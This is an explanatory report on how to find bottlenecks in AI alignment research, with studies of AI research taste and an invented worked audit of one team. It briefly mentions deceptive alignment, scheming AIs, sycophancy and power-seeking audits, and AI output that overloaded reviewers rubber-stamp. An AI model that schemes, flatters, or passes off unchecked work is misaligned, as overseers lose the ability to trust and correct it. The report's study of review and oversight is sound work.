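Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when the sensors people rely on may be wrong. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After this happens enough times, most of the people left are working on easy problems. Wentworth also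 thinks that individuals flinch when they glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way in, then return to an easier version and justify doing so.

The selection argument shows that a steady flow of publishable results is weak evidence that a field is working on what matters. It doesn't show that Bob's problem is the wrong one. Wentworth mostly assumes that the easy problems aren't the right ones, but acknowledges that they could be.

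Carlsmith argues that some questions that once seemed purely theoretical, including some about deceptive alignment, have become testable as models improved. Empirical work can also improve the tools for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reproduce them. If methods like this work, people could use them to evaluate AI research that they can't judge directly. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that we can build AI systems as good at alignment research as top human experts without major conceptual advances first, but expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need a lot of conceptual work.

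Wentworth lists almost exactly this hope, that near-term AIs will solve the harder problems, as a rationalization, though that doesn't make it false. The disagreement is largely about whether methods that work where we know the answers will also work where we don't, and Carlsmith concedes that this is harder to test in fields like philosophy and futurism.

A team can look for the same drift in its own records by having outsiders rate the importance and tractability of every proposal it considered, including the ones it dropped. If tractability predicts which proposals it pursued and importance doesn't, Wentworth's objection probably applies to that team.

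### Forecasting which experiments will succeed

Chan and colleagues observed in March 2026 that AI benchmarks mostly covered software engineering and neglected generating and prioritizing research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) was an early exception. It tested whether people and models could tell which of two published ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks, such as which of two jailbreaks had succeeded more often. Jiaxin Wen later led Anthropic's experiment with nine agents.

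The researchers recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language processing, including alignment. The experts' majority votes were right on 48.9 percent of 45 pairs, about the same as guessing. The researchers also finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. This system scored 64.4 percent on the same 45 pairs and 77 percent on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Leading models without the finetuning did no better than chance on the full test.

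In the comparison with experts, the system got 29 answers right and the experts got 22. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60 percent, but this means choosing the experts after seeing their results. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, and coin flips would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time. Most of the evidence that models can learn this skill therefore comes from the large test. The comparison with experts mainly shows that they find the task hard. Experts also struggle in other fields. In *SciPredict*, they were right only about 20 percent of the time on physics, biology and chemistry experiments.

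Two tests from October 2026 used new experiments instead of published ones. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight problems with clear scores. Participants only described the experiments they wanted, and the same AI agent did all the coding, so programming skill couldn't decide the outcome. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and at least one concerned making models resist adversarial prompts. On such problems, choosing the next experiment no longer seems to be a skill that only people have.

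In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI models chose the research questions. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments, usually five at a time. They forecast each result and ranked the proposals. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. A panel of AI auditors and novelty judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new.

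The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than always picking the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents produced plenty of worthwhile proposals, but their rankings added little, which is roughly Team C's situation. However, the papers weren't about alignment, and no human expert checked the auditors' verdicts.

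### Tests on alignment proposals

The TASTE benchmark comes closer to alignment research. To build it, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 proposals for each of the 45 research questions they kept, 3,600 in all, then cut these to 135. Proposals were therefore easy to produce, but judging them was much harder, and researchers' first judgments agreed barely more often than chance.

Recordings of the researchers' discussions help explain why:

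| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading, confusing text or uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt | 28% | Clearer proposals and instructions |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% | Experiments |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | An agreed set of priorities |
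| Other | 19% | |

More than a third of the disagreement might disappear if people wrote more clearly and read more. A team with low agreement should try that before concluding that its members have poor judgment.

In the August 2026 TASTE study, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the final pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. The best models beat experts on TasteVal, but both results can hold because TasteVal scores what happens when someone runs the experiments, while TASTE scores agreement with people. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points on TASTE whenever it was right and they were wrong.

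*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test in which seven models were given only the headline claim from each of four finished alignment papers and asked to guess the remaining experiments in up to 64 tries. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden claims from one paper but only two of seven from another.

The harder paper, on conditional misalignment, came from many of the same people as the insecure-code result. Five of its hidden claims concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which training prompts openly ask for bad behavior so that the trained model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Revealing one of these claims barely helped the models find the others.

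A researcher building a similar test doubted the results, citing the small samples and a mistaken claim that two models had memorized one of the papers. The author accepted the correction. The test also counts a good experiment as a miss if the original team didn't run it, so it measures a paper's predictability more directly than a model's judgment.

### Why agreement and forecasting can miss importance

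Agreement among raters is good evidence that some judgments are correct, even though nobody can reduce those judgments to a rule. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging whether a picture contains a bus. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the raters share a blind spot.

The way researchers calculate agreement can also make it look better than it is. In Wen and colleagues' study of research ideas, individual experts were wrong half the time but agreed with their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time. Each expert's own vote counted toward that majority, so if all five experts in a group had tossed coins, they would still have agreed with it about 69 percent of the time.

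Forecasting skill is a flawed measure for a different reason, because the easiest experiments to forecast are often the least worth running. A yes-or-no experiment with even odds provides one bit of information. If everyone is already 95 percent sure of the answer, it provides about 0.29 bits on average. A researcher who proposes only experiments with obvious results could have an excellent forecasting record.

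Judging the four models in Kanke's results by how often their predictions came true would have favored the ones with more obvious ideas. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers thought both went beyond the original paper and weren't obvious. However, the results they predicted occurred in only 25 percent of their sound experiments, compared with 52 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT models often set stricter thresholds, which may explain part of the difference.

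Forecasting tests also need an outcome to forecast. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on results from public leaderboards, so it leaves out questions that have no leaderboard. Citations cover more kinds of work but can reflect fashion. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* found that models from late 2025 were poor at predicting how quickly papers would collect citations. Tests of either kind might not have favored the insecure-code experiment, which was a low priority even for the person who ran it.

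### Testing one team

An auditor can still learn a lot by combining several imperfect tests:

| Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Outsiders review all proposals each quarter | If fewer survive than the team can run, their reasons show whether the team lacks proposals or precise questions |
| Reviewers rank proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the team runs some from the bottom of the list | If low-ranked projects do as well as high-ranked ones, the ranking isn't helping |
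| Researchers forecast results before each experiment | If they do no better than the usual success rate, they have little idea what will work |
| Two people independently interpret the same results | If they reach different conclusions, the team may have trouble judging results |

The second test matters most for Team C. Few teams could run every proposal, as Kanke did, but a team with eight slots a year could use two of them for randomly selected proposals it had rejected. One team would learn little from two projects, so several teams would need to pool their results. Outsiders should grade the findings for importance without knowing which projects the teams had originally chosen.

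A funder could go further and randomly give some teams extra ideas, others extra review, and others both or neither. The ideas should come in two forms, since a list of topics would help Team A but not Team B, while fully specified questions would help both. Some of the teams given review should get help choosing projects, and others should get help interpreting results.

Chen and colleagues ran a version of the first half of this experiment on AI agents and found that starting from a human researcher's idea didn't help. When they made the agents propose more unusual methods, the winning method did much better in behavioral audits for power seeking but worse in audits for sycophancy.

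The human ideas also show how hard it is to predict which ideas will work. Experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop each proposal but couldn't revise it after seeing results. For three of the seven alignment failures they worked on, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities. All these problems had benchmarks, however, and Anthropic researchers suspect that the constraint on such problems is shifting to evaluation design. The experiment provides little evidence about teams that are still looking for a precise question.

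### What a rating of ten research areas can show

The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* estimates which research areas AI will speed up tenfold first. It rates five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI can speed up the work more easily. The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities.

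Alignment theory has the lowest rating of the ten, and even that depends heavily on one factor:

| Factor | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 2.12 | 1.0 | 2.12 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.50 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Available data | 3.00 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Good feedback | 1.38 | 2.5 | 3.45 |
| Little need for compute | 10.00 | 2.5 | 25.00 |
| Low risk from scheming AIs | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
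| Incentives for AI companies | 1.88 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Total | | 8.6 | 34.76 |

Alignment theory's rating of 4.04 is its 34.76 points divided by 8.6. It gets 25 of those points, or 72 percent, from needing little compute. Without that factor, its rating would be 1.6.

Because the work needs little compute, a shortage of chips won't prevent extra labor from helping, but the low scores for feedback and insight suggest that it might not help anyway. Adding the factors lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, as if the work could proceed without anyone being able to judge it. A weighted geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, would reduce the rating from 4.0 to about 2.7.

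The gap between safety and capabilities also depends on very few scores. If both groups had the same average feedback score, the gap would shrink from 1.24 to about 0.06. The post's conclusion that capabilities research will speed up first therefore rests largely on its assumption that safety research has worse feedback. That assumption is plausible, and Carlsmith gives good reasons for it, but the model doesn't test it.

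The scores are subjective. The author spent about a week on the project, read a sample of papers and AI-written reports, and averaged their own ratings with those of three AI systems, giving their own more weight. The author describes the conclusions as highly uncertain and sensitive to the weights. After one pilot interview, the author also recommended against asking researchers to rate things on abstract scales from 1 to 10, although the model uses such ratings.

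One commenter expects the feedback scores to change as AI systems take on tasks lasting weeks, because capability tests will take longer while many alignment tests may still be short. Giving the scores to two decimal places doesn't resolve that kind of disagreement. The post recommends repeated experiments on how much AI tools speed up researchers in different areas, which would replace some of its guesses with measurements.

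## A worked audit of one alignment team

An auditor can use time records, surveys, queue records, agent logs and trials on the same team, and learns most by comparing them. Chan and colleagues recommend using metrics in combination because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. The comparison works best if the auditor writes down in advance what each explanation predicts:

| Measure | Ideas are scarce | Building is scarce | Compute is scarce | Judgment is scarce |
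|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time use | Builders have spare hours or repeat old experiments | Builders have no spare hours | People spend time shrinking experiments to fit the chips | Reviewers have no spare hours, even if review is a small share of the team's time |
| Queues | Vague proposals wait for someone to make them testable | Testable proposals wait for a builder | Built experiments wait for chips | Finished experiments wait for assessment |
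| Survey trades | Staff would give up compute for help framing questions | Staff would give up compute for an engineer | Staff would give up a new hire for compute | Staff would give up compute for a senior researcher or outside evaluation |
| AI-assisted task mix | Agents mostly run variations on old experiments | Agents do a lot of building, but people have to finish it | Agents prepare runs that can't start | Agents finish work that nobody reads |
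| Extra resources | Only precise questions raise output | Only more building capacity raises output | Only more compute raises output | Only more review raises output |

The last column describes slow review. Inaccurate review might leave no queue at all.

Some evidence supports the pattern in that column, though none of it is specific to alignment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that agents can often produce a result before anyone has a reliable way to judge it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe running groups of coding agents for several weeks, mostly on optimization theory and physical science. They estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. But they also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which only 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of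 that time checking its output, so a backlog isn't inevitable.

### The first 13 weeks

The team in this audit and all its numbers and results are invented. It has ten people: seven who build and run experiments, two senior researchers who assess the results, and a manager. A result counts as adopted if the senior researchers accept it and another team changes its methods or plans because of it. Dropping a misleading test counts as such a change.

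| Measure | First quarter |
|---|---|
| Proposals | 30 |
| Experiments built | 24 |
| Experiments run | 20 |
| Experiments assessed | 10 |
| Results adopted | 4 |
| Median wait for compute | 2 working days |
| Median wait for senior review | 15 working days |
| Share of staff time spent building | 45% |
| Share of staff time spent on review | 10% |
| First choice in the survey | Compute (7 of 10 people) |

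Faster building wouldn't increase the number of experiments this team assesses. The builders start a new experiment as soon as they hand over the last one, so doubling their speed might let them run 26 experiments instead of 20, but the senior researchers would still assess only 10. Estimating the gain from the time records alone would miss this, because that calculation assumes the stages run in series. Under that assumption, building has an output elasticity of 0.45 and review 0.10, so doubling the speed of building would raise output by 29 percent, compared with 5 percent for review.

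Compute was the most common answer in the survey, and all seven people who chose it are builders. They notice a two-day wait for chips more than a three-week wait for review because they have moved on to other work by the review stage. Both senior researchers chose outside evaluation, and the manager chose another engineer. The builders could still be right in one respect, since some say they would study larger models if they had more compute. That might make each result more valuable, and queue records don't measure the value of results.

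The queues suggest that review limits the team's throughput. At the end of the quarter, ten finished experiments were waiting for review, while only one experiment that the team had built but not run was waiting for chips. The team also built three others that it didn't run, but it abandoned those because of faults.

The agent logs show a lot of building and many unopened analyses, which is consistent with a shortage of either building capacity or review. Idle agents are also weak evidence of which stage is the bottleneck. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, but an agent costs little while it waits, and the person may be doing something more useful than answering it.

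### The growing backlog

The team finishes 20 experiments a quarter and assesses 10, so the backlog grows by

(20 − 10) / 13 = 0.77 experiments a week

Each assessment takes the two senior researchers 1.3 weeks, including rerunning the main analysis. If they take results in order of arrival and nothing changes, a backlog that started at zero will grow like this:

| End of quarter | Results waiting | Wait for the next result to arrive |
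|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 weeks |
| 2 | 20 | 26 weeks |
| 4 | 40 | 52 weeks |

Little's law doesn't apply here because the queue isn't steady.

The median wait of 15 working days makes the problem look much smaller than it is, because it covers only the ten results that reached a reviewer. If the results arrived at even intervals, the first of those ten had no wait and the tenth waited almost six weeks. The oldest of the ten results still without a reviewer had already waited six and a half weeks.

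The waiting results might still not be worth assessing, so the team needs to test a random sample of them.

### Extra review for half the experiments

In the second quarter, a funder pays an outside senior researcher for 260 hours of review. The team sets its old backlog aside and again finishes 20 experiments. Each time two experiments finish, a coin toss determines which one gets access to the extra review.

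The two groups must not compete for the same reviewers. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, studied trials in which a limited staff delivers part of the treatment, such as calls to patients who have stopped taking their medicine. They show that enrolling more people without adding staff can shrink the measured effect and even make the trial less likely to detect it. This team could also overestimate the benefit of extra review, because senior researchers who favored the experiments chosen for it would have less time for the others.

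The senior researchers normally spend 520 hours a quarter on assessments, or 52 hours on each. For the trial, they reserve 260 hours for each group:

| | Ordinary review | Extra review |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments finished | 10 | 10 |
| Hours of review | 260 | 520 |
| Experiments assessed | 5 | 10 |
| Results adopted | 2 | 5 |

The table includes the hours because Boutilier and colleagues advise reporting the level of service along with the outcome. Otherwise, a reader can't tell an ineffective treatment from one that was understaffed.

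The share of experiments with adopted results was 50 percent with extra review and 20 percent without it. If that difference held for all 20 experiments in a quarter, extra review would produce six more adopted results. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −11 to 60 percentage points, or from two fewer adopted results to 12 more. Even if extra review had no effect, at least five of the seven adopted results would land in the extra-review group about 17 percent of the time. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent would need about 80 experiments in each group, which would take this team two years.

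The trial alone therefore can't establish that extra review increases adoption, but it helps show whether the results awaiting review are any good. Over the two quarters, the reviewers assessed 25 experiments and other teams adopted the results of 11, or 44 percent, with an interval from 27 to 63 percent. A result can count as adopted only after someone assesses it, so ten more assessments a quarter should add about four adopted results, with a plausible range of three to six.

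This estimate is more precise because it relies on more assumptions. It assumes that the waiting results are as good as those already assessed, which is likely when reviewers take results in order or at random. It also assumes that the outside reviewer is as strict as the senior researchers, which the auditor can check by having both independently assess a few of the same experiments.

At $150 an hour, an assessment costs $7,800, and each additional adopted result costs about $18,000. That price may justify buying more review, even though the trial was small. The trial didn't test compute, so it doesn't settle the builders' request for larger experiments.

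### A second round, with a different shortage

After the trial, 15 results are waiting, ten from the first quarter and five from the group with ordinary review. The funder pays for a permanent third reviewer and some temporary help, and the team clears the queue by the end of the third quarter. In the fourth quarter, the auditor repeats all the measurements.

The team now writes 32 proposals but builds only 12 experiments. It runs and assesses 11 of them, and other teams adopt five of the results. The median wait for review is two days. Building takes 30 percent of staff time, down from 45, and the builders spend many of their spare hours on new versions of old experiments. Six of the seven now want help framing questions more than they want compute.

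In the first quarter, 26 of the 30 proposals stated what result would count against them. Now only 12 of the 32 do, because the team has used up most of the questions that its existing tests could answer. Counting proposals alone would not reveal this shortage. Adopted results have risen only from four to five, so someone who counted only those might decide that the new reviewer had achieved almost nothing.

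The time records, queues and survey now all suggest a shortage of precise questions, so the team brings in a researcher with experience in formalization. The researcher has time to work on only ten of the 20 vague proposals, for two days each, and the team chooses the ten by coin toss. Six of those become testable, compared with one of the other ten. The difference is 50 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 75.

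This result is clearer than the one for review, but it concerns testable questions rather than adopted results. In the fourth quarter, 12 experiments led to five adopted results. At that rate, five more testable questions would lead to about two more adopted results, or fewer if the new questions are harder to answer.

### When to act and when to test

The two rounds follow the same rule. If independent measures agree on the limiting stage, the team should act on it. If they conflict, the team should run the easiest test that can distinguish between the competing explanations. After each change, it should measure everything again.

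In the first quarter, the time records, survey and queues pointed to three different stages, so the team tested review. The trial was too small to be conclusive alone, but its result matched the queue records, and together they justified hiring a reviewer. In the fourth quarter, the measures pointed to the same stage from the start, so the team could act immediately. It randomized the help only because there wasn't enough for every proposal.

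Two measures are independent only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The builders' diaries and survey answers both come from people who rarely see what happens to a result after they hand it over, so agreement between those two sources would be much weaker evidence than agreement between either one and the queue records.

The amount of evidence a team needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Hiring an outside reviewer for three months is easy to reverse, so weak evidence may be enough. Replacing three engineers with a computing cluster should require much stronger evidence.

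### When people adjust to the measures

The rule fails if staff change their behavior to improve the numbers. Campbell (1976) warned in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it (Campbell's law). An audit that determines who gets money or staff creates this pressure.

Suppose the manager tells the senior researchers to clear the queue without extra help. They could halve each review to 26 hours and assess all 20 experiments. They might then accept 12 results, and if other teams used them all, the number of adopted results would triple. But if outsiders later found that seven of the 12 were wrong, the team would have only five sound results, and other teams would already be relying on the seven bad ones. Meanwhile, the auditor would see no queue and might advise the funder to buy compute.

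Patent examiners provide evidence that rushed reviewers accept more. When the US patent office promotes examiners, it gives them less time for each application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) found that promoted examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman argued that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points.

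Counting reviews won't reveal the problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied code changes in open-source AI projects. Among changes with no detected AI use, people reviewed about 80 percent both in early 2024 and in the most recent quarters, but comments per line of code fell by more than half. Fewer comments might mean better code, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention. Pistillo and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers must choose between rubber-stamping AI work and handing the review to more AI agents. Either choice would shorten this team's queue.

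The auditor should therefore have outsiders repeat a random sample of the reviews. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the work is faulty, nine random checks have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fault. If there are only 20 reviews to draw from, seven checks are enough. Bodkin and colleagues also propose asking the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it to an independent auditor, without AI-generated answers and at short notice so that they can't rehearse. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how people reviewed each AI-generated output and what defects emerged later. This check is slower, because defects in scientific papers may be found long after publication.

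Staff can also raise the count by splitting their work into more papers. If the team publishes each of its four adopted results as three short papers, it will have 12 papers but no additional knowledge. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) argues that narrow measures of scientific productivity already reward speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigor. Outside raters should see the whole quarter's output together and count papers that report the same finding as one result.

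Dropping hard questions is more difficult to detect because it leaves no faulty result to find. *Campbell's Law* recounts that Campbell noticed the same problem in policing, where forces judged by the share of crimes they solve may fail to record some complaints, or wait to record them until they have solved the crime.

Suppose five of the team's 20 experiments concern deception and each takes 100 hours to review, while the other 15 take 36 hours each. The average is 52 hours, so the senior researchers can assess 10 experiments in their 520 hours. If the team stops studying deception, the senior researchers can assess 14 of the other experiments in the same time. The queue will grow more slowly and the number of adopted results will probably rise, although nobody has become better at reviewing and the team has abandoned what may be its most important work.

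Outside ratings of every proposal, including the dropped ones, would help catch this as well as a drift toward easier problems. The auditor should also ask staff privately which questions they have stopped proposing, since a question nobody writes down won't be on the list.
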